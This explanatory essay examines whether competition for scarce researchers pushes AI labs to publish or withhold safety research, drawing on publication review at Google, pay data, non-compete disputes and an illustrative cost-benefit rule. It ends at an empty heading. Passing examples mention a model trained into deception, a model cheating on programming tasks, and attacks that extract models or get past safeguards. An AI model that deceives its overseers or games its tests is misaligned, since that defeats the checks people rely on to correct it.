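# How competition for researchers shapes what AI labs publish about safety

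## What labs publish, who decides, and why researchers care

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, train the most advanced AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta has a similar lab, as do ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in China. Besides building products, the labs employ scientists, many of them from universities, who run experiments and write up the results. The labs publish some of this work and keep the rest private.

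AI labs seem to publish safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, more freely than capabilities research, which aims to make models more able or cheaper to train. Competition for staff is one possible reason. Few people can do this work, many of them want their findings to be public, and a lab that forbids publication may lose them. But competition could also discourage publication, since rivals may learn something valuable from a lab's papers.

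### Forms of release

Computer scientists traditionally publish their work as conference papers. Other specialists review the submissions, and the conference accepts some of them. Most machine-learning papers reach readers earlier as preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers post on a public server before peer review or instead of it. A preprint can contain as much detail as a conference paper, and it puts a public date on the result.

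A company alone decides how much to tell in its blog posts. Some posts link to a full paper, and others give only a summary. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had to search the companies' websites as well as a preprint server, and they left out anything the companies had not shared as a paper.

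A system card is a report that a lab issues with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It follows the timetable of a product launch and takes substantial work to write. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Labs have pledged to make such disclosures, but they control the timing and length. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, which critics said appeared to break commitments the company had made at the White House in 2023. Critics also complained that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was too short.

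A lab can also show what a model did and say little about how the model was able to do it. For example, a mathematician can check every line of the proofs that AI models wrote in late 2026 and still learn almost nothing about the training that enabled the models to write them.

These forms of publication differ in how much they help the lab's rivals and how much credit they give the researcher. A detailed methods paper lets a competitor repeat the work, while a demonstration shows only that the work is possible, so the lab loses more to rivals by publishing the methods paper. The methods paper also carries its authors' names, whereas a system card often goes out under the company's name.

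### Where safety research ends and capabilities research begins

Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its outputs), robustness (keeping a model well behaved on strange or hostile inputs) and tests for dangerous abilities. Capabilities research includes new model designs, better training data and more efficient use of chips. The two are defined by their purpose, but a technique developed for one may serve the other just as well.

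Researchers originally developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, a way to steer a system by human judgement. A language model first learns to predict text, which alone does not make it answer questions well or refuse dangerous requests. To correct that, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score highly on those predictions. The method also made chatbots much more useful, because the answers people prefer are mostly the helpful ones.

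Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates the two kinds of research. They assigned each paper in their collection to the one safety topic it fit best, and the largest topic was improving human feedback. A lab that publishes a lot under that heading may be sharing safety work, product development, or both, and counting its papers doesn't show which.

The overlap also gives a lab a commercial reason to withhold a safety result, since a method that makes models both safer and more capable could also help a competitor. Delaney and colleagues mention national security and the tedium of writing a paper as reasons unrelated to competition. They add that interpretability work is fairly harmless to publish, whereas some robustness work could show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. For all these reasons, labs publish selectively, and the public record differs from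 the work they have done.

### How publication review works

Before researchers at a lab can publish a paper, it has to pass publication review, the internal process that decides whether, when and in what wording it may be released. Outsiders know most about the process Google used in 2020, because internal emails reached the press during a dispute over one paper. Other labs may work differently, and Google may have changed its process since.

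The paper was about the risks of large language models, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, was one of its authors. Google employees described how the company handled the paper in an open letter covered by VentureBeat (2020). Nearly 30 colleagues reviewed the draft. A subject expert and Gebru's manager approved it in September, and it went through an internal system named PubApprove. In November, managers told the authors to retract the paper or remove their names.

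Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, gave a different account in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full. Dean wrote that all papers bound for outside venues went through review and that reviewers needed two weeks, but the authors gave them one day and submitted the paper without waiting. According to Dean, a team from several departments later judged that the paper ignored too much relevant research, such as work on making large models more energy-efficient. Gebru's own email, on the same page, describes notifying the public relations and policy staff before the writing began and hearing nothing from them for two months except requests for updates. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation.

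The accounts conflict on whether the authors followed the rules, but they agree that people well above an author's manager could reverse an approval already given.

Google's standard review included a check for trade secrets. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had added a check for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race or political affiliation. The dozens of sensitive topics included the oil industry, China, religion and bias in Google's own services.

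Review can change a paper without stopping it. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study of recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video on YouTube. The draft had warned of disinformation and political polarisation, according to Dave and Dastin, while the published version said that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. In another case, researchers found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Google published the finding after the researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, but the researchers removed a discussion of the laws that such a leak might break.

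Delay is the milder outcome. Some labs impose an embargo, a fixed wait between finishing work and being allowed to publish it. Google DeepMind's lasts six months for "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that Meta added a round of review for its research group, which annoyed some members.

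A reviewer may object to a paper on commercial, legal, reputational or scientific grounds. Scientific objections are the hardest for an outsider to judge, because a sincere criticism and a pretext can use the same words. Concerns about reputation may affect safety work in particular. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a paper describing a safety problem will have more trouble in review if it offers no solution. A reviewer may also object that a paper could endanger the public, and *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends that labs set up boards of safety and security staff to check for catastrophic risks before publication.

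### Why publication matters to a researcher

Scientists' attachment to publishing is much older than AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold one another to. Universalism means judging claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of the claimant's nationality, race or standing. Disinterestedness, in Merton's sense, depends on control rather than noble motives. Fellow experts can check results, so scientists rarely gain by cheating. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in. The fourth norm, "communism" (the quotation marks are Merton's), makes findings the common property of the scientific community.

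Common ownership is the norm that conflicts with publication review. Merton argued that discoverers cannot own a law of nature and get only recognition and esteem for sharing it. Recognition depends on publication and goes to whoever was first, which is why scientists quarrel so bitterly over priority, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm" and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an English natural philosopher whose colleagues admired his talent but disapproved of his leaving important discoveries unpublished.

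Merton described what scientists approve of, which is not always what they do, and he saw that common ownership of findings was incompatible with treating technology as private property. Researchers at AI labs work under both systems. The reward for being first also makes delay risky, because researchers whose finding sits in review for months can lose all credit for it if someone else publishes it in the meantime. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, an added approval step at Google could leave researchers "scooped" in this way. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* proposes that labs store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives. Such an archive could later prove who came first, but researchers would gain no esteem from it while it stayed closed.

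Economists call this wish to choose one's problems, publish and win the respect of peers a "taste for science", and distinguish it from the desire for pay. Researchers seem willing to accept lower salaries to satisfy it. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite studies in which industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower.

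Researchers also have a more practical motive to publish. When they change jobs, they leave behind the code, the data and the internal reports, and may not be free to describe them, but any future employer can read their published papers. *People management* (2017), an account of how Google organises its engineers, describes the bar for research scientists as extremely high and lists "a great publication record" among the requirements. Many people with doctorates did not meet that bar and worked as software engineers instead.

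Papers may count for less among the most sought-after researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes them as bringing judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. A paper can't convey these qualities, and in a small community people hear from one another who is good. A public record probably matters most to researchers whom other labs don't yet know.

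### The labour market in 2026

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the data firm Zeki tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies. Zeki works from public information and may undercount. Far fewer people make the news when they change jobs, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes labs that invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small group.

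Pay for those few has reached extraordinary levels. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, Sanders and Schneier write. The top packages in China are about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). These extremes are a poor guide to what an ordinary lab researcher earns. OpenAI and Anthropic can also attract researchers with shares, which could rise sharply in value if the companies go public.

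Researchers move often, mostly between the same companies. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper left it for Anthropic in the same week. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Zeki figures that Nolan reports, 60% of the researchers and engineers who quit Google DeepMind over the preceding year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

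However, short service can reflect rapid hiring rather than departures. The median researcher at Anthropic has been there 0.8 years, according to 宁明亮Seerning's (2026) essay on AI pay, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. But Zeki puts the growth of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at about 152% a year. A workforce growing at that rate doubles in roughly nine months, so half its members would have less than nine months' service even if nobody quit. Figures from the investment firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), show that Anthropic had the best retention of the big labs in 2025, at 80% of the people it had hired over two years. Meta, by contrast, hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026).

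Money explains only part of this movement. Top researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. In a separate article on the June departures, Axios also cited a lab's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Neither article mentions the freedom to publish.

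## The view that competition for researchers keeps labs publishing

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI was announced, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained in a private email why it should share its research. He was replying to a message that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had sent to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's backers, and that Musk had forwarded. Hassabis had written that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and had linked to a blog post arguing the point. Sutskever said the post was about the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities grow very suddenly. As he described the argument, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

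Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI (2024) quoted those words in March 2024, in a post answering a lawsuit by Musk, but the main text of the post does not include the rest of his sentence. In the court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Sutskever adds that sharing everything is "definitely the right strategy" in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answers "Yup".

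This is good evidence of motive, because Sutskever was writing to colleagues rather than trying to impress recruits or regulators. Other emails from the period show how much hiring mattered to the founders. In February 2016, Musk wanted a result within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice, according to an archive released in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever replied that AI was still missing key ideas, which come from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less.

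In July 2017 Sutskever still thought that a shortage of "smart people trying out ideas" was holding OpenAI back, and planned to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. But he also wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected to increase hardware spending exponentially each year. A lab with such hardware plans needs investors as well as researchers, and investors usually want something that competitors can't copy. In the 2016 email, Sutskever had left room for OpenAI to share less later, because he defended openness as a recruiting strategy only for a limited time.

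### What other employers have said

Apple at first treated its AI findings as intellectual property and did not let its researchers publish them. According to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI director, warned in November 2016 that this secrecy could stop Apple from hiring the best people. LeCun was recruiting from the same pool, so he had an interest in saying this. But 9to5Mac's *Apple AI researchers will be able to publish* describes researchers who felt they would no longer belong to the scientific community if they couldn't share their work.

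In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, told a conference in Barcelona that the company would start publishing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016), Salakhutdinov said Apple wanted to attract and keep top researchers. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) calls this the most likely explanation, and raises the question of whether Apple would release many of its findings or only those it considered safe to disclose. Apple's first AI paper soon followed, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple’s AI team publishes its first research paper* reported.

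DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has gone much further than Apple. It publishes its methods and releases its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained this policy in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek had just released a design that cut one of a model's main memory needs to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, and the interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy it. Liang answered that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, while technical staff get "a great sense of accomplishment" when others build on their work. He added that openness earned DeepSeek respect and made it culturally attractive.

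Other Chinese labs may reason similarly. Tiezhen Wang used to work with researchers across Asia for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a podcast summarised in Brapodd's *The reasons to open-source and the future of AI bootstrapping* (2026), Wang says the makers of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax use openness to win attention and recruit.

According to the website Neuron Makers, LeCun agreed to set up Facebook's lab on terms that included publication. Facebook later became Meta, and in February 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave investors several reasons for releasing the weights of its Llama models. One, quoted by Slashdot, was that people want to work on open systems that others will widely adopt, which "helps us recruit the best people at Meta". Zuckerberg added that Meta's main advantage lay in its data and products, so it lost little by giving Llama away.

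Liang and Zuckerberg were talking mostly about capabilities work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar argument about safety. He describes a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a good practice and its competitors feel pressure to follow. Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasts this with a "race to the bottom", in which companies rush out products without minding the risks.

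Amodei's main example is interpretability. In a November 2024 interview, published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that Anthropic had worked on interpretability for three or four years without any commercial use for it, and had shared the results publicly. He said the work was "often a draw" for recruits. He would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and soon those companies had interpretability teams too. Some copied Anthropic because its work inspired them, he said, and others because they didn't want to look less responsible. Anthropic then lost its hiring advantage and had to find something new to offer.

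Amodei's account shows how researchers' wishes could spread a safety practice from lab to lab without regulation. The account also flatters Anthropic, and Amodei gives no figures on how many recruits came for this reason. The practice that spread was having an interpretability team. A researcher might join a lab to work on interpretability and care less about whether the results are published, so the account supports the view about publication only indirectly.

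### A rule for deciding what to release

Sutskever, Liang and Zuckerberg were all weighing how much openness helps with hiring against how much it helps rivals. As a simple rule, a lab releases a paper when doing so saves more on pay and hiring than the lab loses when rivals learn from the paper.

If researchers value publishing, a lab that forbids it has to pay them more than a lab that allows it. Economists call this a compensating differential, the extra pay a job must offer to make up for lacking something workers value. For instance, dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones that need the same skills. The economist Scott Stern found such a differential among job offers to biologists.

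Suppose *n* researchers each earn *w* and would accept a fraction *d* less in return for publishing. Let *h* stand for what the lab saves by filling jobs faster and losing fewer people, and *L* for the leakage cost. The lab publishes if

*n* × *w* × *d* + *h* > *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab employs ten researchers at $1 million a year each, and that each would accept 5% less in return for publishing. If we ignore *h*, the lab saves 10 × $1 million × 0.05 = $500,000 a year by letting them publish. If a safety paper would cost the lab $100,000 in lost advantage, publishing it leaves the lab $400,000 better off. If a new training method would cost it $5 million, publishing would leave the lab $4.5 million worse off, so it doesn't publish the method. The lab would break even on the method only if the researchers accepted a 50% pay cut.

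The same sum gives different answers for other kinds of work:

| Illustrative case | Saving | Leakage cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety paper of little use to rivals | $500,000 | $100,000 | Publish |
| New training method | $500,000 | $5 million | Withhold |
| Safety technique that also improves the product | $500,000 | $2 million | Withhold |
| Training method that rivals already know | $500,000 | $50,000 | Publish |

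Nobody in this example cares whether AI is safe. The lab publishes the first paper because it would help competitors very little, and it would publish a capabilities paper that helped them equally little. But safety papers probably help competitors less on average, so outsiders would see a lab that shares most of its safety research and guards most of its capabilities research. They might wrongly conclude that the lab is acting out of a sense of responsibility. A better test of a lab's concern for safety is whether it publishes safety findings that would help competitors a lot, like the technique in the third row.

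The rule also explains why open labs can differ so much in what they release. Liang put DeepSeek's loss from leakage, *L*, at about zero, so any benefit to staff justifies publishing, even when the paper reveals a new model design. A lab that leads the field has more to lose from the same paper. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, so Liang's estimate doesn't seem to have changed much as the company grew.

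An embargo can also make sense under the rule. Rivals often work out a method for themselves, so keeping it secret becomes less valuable over time. If the value of the $5 million method halves every six months, it falls below $500,000 after about 20 months, and the lab could then publish. A six-month embargo changes the decision only for papers with a leakage cost between $500,000 and $1 million when the work is finished. This assumes that researchers don't mind waiting. If they fear that someone else will publish first, the delay also reduces the saving.

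In this simple model, a lab gains as much from openness when its rivals are closed as when they are open. Each researcher in the example values publication at $50,000 a year, so a closed lab has to pay $50,000 more than open rivals to hire the same person, and an open lab can pay $50,000 less than closed rivals. Even if every lab is closed, the first to open up gains an advantage in hiring, provided its leakage cost is low enough. Amodei describes something similar when recruits choose Anthropic for work that other labs don't yet offer.

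However, researchers accept lower pay because they expect a lab to let them publish in future, rather than bargaining over each paper, and the lab can change its mind once they have joined. Sutskever's 2016 plan, in which OpenAI would recruit people with openness and then become less open, had this weakness. A researcher who foresaw the change would ask for more money at the start or for some guarantee. A lab that blocks one valuable paper may also lose its staff's trust in its promises about other papers, and would then lose more than it saved by blocking that one. This risk should make labs somewhat more willing to allow publication than the simple rule implies, at least while they are still hiring people who care about it.

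### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that researchers can leave. Many can, given how often they move between the big labs. LeCun left Meta partly because of talk of restricting publications, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic partly over limits on publishing. But a researcher who needs enormous computing power has few places to go. A university would allow publication but couldn't supply the computers. Leaving a lab also often means giving up shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over, so a researcher who dislikes a lab's rules may stay anyway.

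Researchers' bargaining power also depends on their scarcity, which Liang doubts will last. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates a recording of his 2026 meeting with investors, which he has not confirmed. In it, he calls the shortage of AI talent a passing phase, like the early shortage of people who could build websites, and expects training to resolve it in two or three years. He was answering a question about the wider industry, and training more competent engineers won't necessarily produce more of the few people labs compete for hardest. Still, if he is right and DeepSeek stays open after the shortage ends, hiring can't be the main reason for its openness.

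The view also assumes that researchers value publication enough to give something up for it. Even Liang's evidence for this is mixed. Asked in 2024 how DeepSeek would remain the first choice for people working on language models, Liang said that the world's hardest problems attract top talent most. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek's managers try to keep required tasks to half of working time and let staff spend the rest on research of their own choosing. They also avoid celebrating individual researchers. A lab can therefore satisfy part of researchers' taste for science by giving them freedom inside the company, without revealing anything to rivals.

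Meta's recent history is harder to reconcile with the view. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta was hiring aggressively at the time, so if competition for researchers kept labs open, Meta should have been most open then. A year and a half earlier, Zuckerberg had told investors that openness helped with hiring. On the summer 2025 earnings call, he told them that so many people were excited to join because Meta had everything it needed to build leading models and deliver them to billions of people (Meta, 2025).

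Meta changed direction again in August 2026, when it said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that America should have the best open models in the world and that restricting foreign ones would not work. His argument was about competition between countries and did not appear to involve recruitment.

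A defender of the rule could answer that Meta had more to lose from leakage in 2025 as it prepared more advanced models, or that Meta found it simpler to pay researchers more than to let them publish. Both explanations are plausible. But nobody outside a lab can measure how much it would lose from leakage, so a defender can explain any decision afterwards by assuming a suitable amount. Testing the rule requires some independent sign of that loss, such as how quickly competitors adopt a published method.

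Companies also have reasons for openness that have nothing to do with hiring. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release language models. Reviewing earlier work, they note that Zuckerberg has explained Llama's openness as a way to build an ecosystem in which more users help to improve the model. They describe the existing evidence on motives as largely anecdotal. The statements by Apple, DeepSeek and Meta are anecdotal too, and when an executive mentions recruitment among several reasons, we can't tell how much it mattered.

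Prestige also has limits. Open models bring smaller labs global attention but don't cover the enormous cost of training, as Taipei Times (2026) observed when Alibaba began to move away from releasing its models. Under the rule, the saving on pay may stay about the same while the commercial value of secrecy grows, so a lab could become more closed even though its researchers want to publish as much as ever.

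Even if researchers can leave and do value publication, the argument works only if safety papers satisfy them. The worked example assumes that all ten researchers would accept lower pay in return for the safety paper. But people usually want to publish their own work. If eight of the ten develop training methods, a colleague's paper on interpretability does little for their reputations, and they may resent a policy that lets safety staff publish while they can't. The lab then saves only 2 × $50,000 = $100,000, which equals the leakage cost, so it has no reason to prefer publication. With only one safety researcher, publishing would lose the lab $50,000.

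The view applies best to a lab with many safety researchers, or with capabilities researchers who also want the lab to share its safety work. Some may want this because they worry about AI and prefer an employer that helps others make it safe. Amodei's recruits seem to include such people. They value publishing a paper partly because other labs will use it, and they might accept lower pay for that even when their own names are not on the paper. Even a lab that did not care about safety would have to take these researchers' concern into account.

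## The view that competition for researchers makes labs more secretive

Competition for researchers could also make labs more secretive. A lab that can attract researchers with money and shares may not need to let them publish. Its papers help rivals decide whom to hire away, and people who leave take knowledge with them, so the lab tries to limit what its researchers know and say. Researchers who own part of the lab may also want it to keep its secrets.

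Competition for customers can also make labs secretive by itself. In *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024), Richard Socher, the chief executive of the AI company You.com, says "everyone was publishing" in the major labs until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By his account, companies then saw how much money they could make by selling models. That explanation would hold even if researchers were plentiful. The view discussed in this section is that bidding for scarce staff makes labs even more secretive.

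### Pay in place of publication

The percentage of pay that researchers would give up to be able to publish can't be the same at every salary. Sanders and Schneier put this discount at roughly 20%, which would be $12.5 million of the $62.5 million a year that Meta reportedly offered one researcher. Few people would give up that much to publish papers. A researcher who values publication at $50,000 a year would give up 5% of a $1 million salary for it, but less than 0.1% of $62.5 million.

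High pay doesn't change the lab's decision by itself, since ten such researchers would still save it $500,000 a year. But labs pay this much because they expect the work to be worth far more, and rivals then stand to gain more by copying it. If researchers are no keener to publish than before, leakage then matters more to the lab than the savings.

Generous pay may also change who applies. Axios, citing an unnamed source, reports that Dario Amodei has worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Such recruits might object less to a ban on publishing. Other researchers fear that their skills will lose value as AI takes over more of AI development. They have good reason to prefer money now to a reputation that would help them get a job in five years.

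However, wealth could have the opposite effect on some people, because someone who already has enough money for life may care more about recognition and be willing to give up more for it. Google DeepMind's recent experience suggests that pay is an imperfect substitute for recognition. According to Fortune (2026), Zeki found that the lab now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12, and its researchers think tighter publication rules may have contributed.

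### Papers as a guide for recruiters

A paper's author list shows rivals who can do the work. Before publication, the lab may be the only employer that knows how good these people are, and so can pay them less than an informed competitor would.

Companies seem to recruit people whose papers attract attention. Sanders and Schneier cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of citations from that of career length, and it doesn't cover moves between labs.

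Google's 2017 paper on the transformer led to both kinds of loss. OpenAI used the design to build the models behind ChatGPT, and Aidan Gomez, one of the paper's eight authors, co-founded Cohere, another AI company, according to Hemmadi. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back another author, Noam Shazeer, and part of the team from his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios. Shazeer then left for OpenAI. Few papers matter this much, and Shazeer offered employers more than his work on this one.

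Even a modest loss of this kind can cancel the benefit of openness. Suppose a lab saves $500,000 a year by letting ten researchers publish, and a rival reads their paper and offers one of them $500,000 a year more to move. Matching the offer would use up the entire saving. The lab could publish under the company's name to hide who did the work, but then the researchers would lose the credit they wanted. This conflict is greatest for researchers whom other labs don't yet know, because they gain the most from a public record and are the easiest to keep if they don't have one.

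### What departing staff take with them

Researchers who change jobs remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) found that when skilled workers carry this knowledge between companies, the productivity gains are two to three times as large as those from other information technology, after accounting for the size of the workforce. "Flat and lean" organisations produced generalists, who carried more knowledge to their next employers.

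Companies can also use hiring to get information from competitors. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

One defence is to divide a lab into compartments, so that people learn only the methods they need for their work. Someone who leaves can then reveal only part of what the lab knows. Compartments can also keep researchers from writing a safety paper at all, because someone who can't see how colleagues trained a model will struggle to explain why the training made it deceptive. The lab also loses some of the versatility that makes generalists useful.

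A lab can also use contracts to delay researchers' moves to rivals. Fortune wrote in June 2025 that Google DeepMind was reportedly enforcing non-compete clauses that barred some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. The lab kept paying them during the wait. If a secret method loses half its value every six months, it is worth only a quarter of its original value to the new employer after a year's wait.

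DeepMind can do this because it is based in London. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are headquartered, does not enforce non-compete clauses. Сизов (2026) reports in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* that British start-ups say this puts them at a disadvantage. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up created by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. It opposed non-competes, long notice periods and gardening leave, in which people who have resigned stay on the payroll but do no work.

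In October, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said some companies had gone "too far" and promised legislation on non-compete clauses (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*). The law may not fully free leading AI researchers. Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* describes a plan to "restrict" the clauses, which could stop short of a ban. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, has endorsed a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. Top researchers would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so they would still face non-competes, though shorter ones. Employers could also turn to longer gardening leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*.

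Other terms restrict what people say. In November 2026, some DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting, says that many had signed the clause as a condition of employment and that dozens joined an internal discussion of it. One employee said the clause was there to "intimidate people" even if Google could not enforce it.

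IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google responded that new hires would no longer face restrictions after leaving, but left existing contracts unchanged. A company mainly worried about recruitment might do this, since it still has to persuade new people to join. So competition for staff can loosen some restrictions while encouraging others.

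Limits on movement also affect how much a lab loses by publishing. If researchers can join a rival next week, the rival may soon learn an unpublished method anyway, so the lab gives away little by publishing it. A non-compete that makes researchers wait a year keeps the method secret for longer, which gives the lab more reason to withhold the paper. It also makes it harder for researchers to threaten to leave over a blocked paper. By the same logic, the constant movement of researchers between Californian labs should weaken those labs' reasons for secrecy.

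### Researchers as shareholders

Researchers who own shares in their lab have a financial stake in its lead over rivals. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge*, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and was reportedly aiming for $2 trillion at its IPO. Its shares could lose much of their value if rivals catch up, so researchers who own them may also want secrecy.

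The effect is tiny for a single paper, though. Suppose a researcher holds $20 million of shares in a company worth $965 billion, or about 0.002% of it. If publishing a training method costs the company $5 million, the researcher's shares lose only about $100. A researcher who values publication at $50,000 would still want to publish. For the shares to lose $50,000, the paper would have to cost the company about $2.4 billion.

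Owning shares could have more effect on how researchers view the lab's publication policy as a whole. They get no credit for their colleagues' papers, but together those papers could substantially lower the value of their shares. They might therefore support strict review in general while hoping for an exception for their own work. There is little direct evidence that researchers think this way, and they have less reason to do so once they can sell their shares.

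### If the leakage cost rises tenfold

Under the simple rule, a lab publishes when the savings on pay and hiring exceed the leakage cost. That cost could rise sharply if labs believe that AI will soon speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 share filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to guard any method that might help a rival build such AI first.

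Suppose that the leakage cost of every paper rises tenfold, while the ten researchers in the earlier example still save the lab $500,000 a year:

| Illustrative case | Old leakage cost | New leakage cost | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test on a public model | $20,000 | $200,000 | Still publish |
| Training method that rivals already know | $50,000 | $500,000 | Break even |
| Safety paper of little use to rivals | $100,000 | $1 million | Stop publishing |
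| Safety technique that also improves the product | $2 million | $20 million | Still withhold |
| New training method | $5 million | $50 million | Still withhold |

The lab was already keeping the new training method and the dual-use safety technique secret, so the rise doesn't change that. But it also stops publishing papers whose leakage cost was between $50,000 and $500,000 before the rise, including the ordinary safety paper. Delays also get longer. If the cost halves every six months, the lab would hold the ordinary safety paper for six months, the same length as Google DeepMind's embargo, and the new training method for about 40 months instead of 20.

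This result depends on the saving staying the same. If pay also rose tenfold and researchers would still give up 5% of it to be able to publish, the lab would save $5 million and make the same decisions as before. Secrecy increases only if the leakage cost grows faster than the value researchers put on publishing.

The risk of publishing would probably rise most for papers that reveal how a lab trains its models. Suppose a team finds a way to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. To explain the method properly, the team may have to describe the tasks, how it scored the answers and when in training it made the change. A competitor could use the same details to build a better programming model.

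Papers about weaknesses in a current product carry a different risk, because attackers could exploit the flaw and customers might switch to a competitor that has disclosed nothing. Companies may also keep successful defences private. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that companies have little reason to describe their protections in as much detail as outsiders describe attacks. It quotes an earlier survey of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. The survey team was "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several types of the attack, though companies may well have had some and kept them secret.

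### The decline of published corporate science

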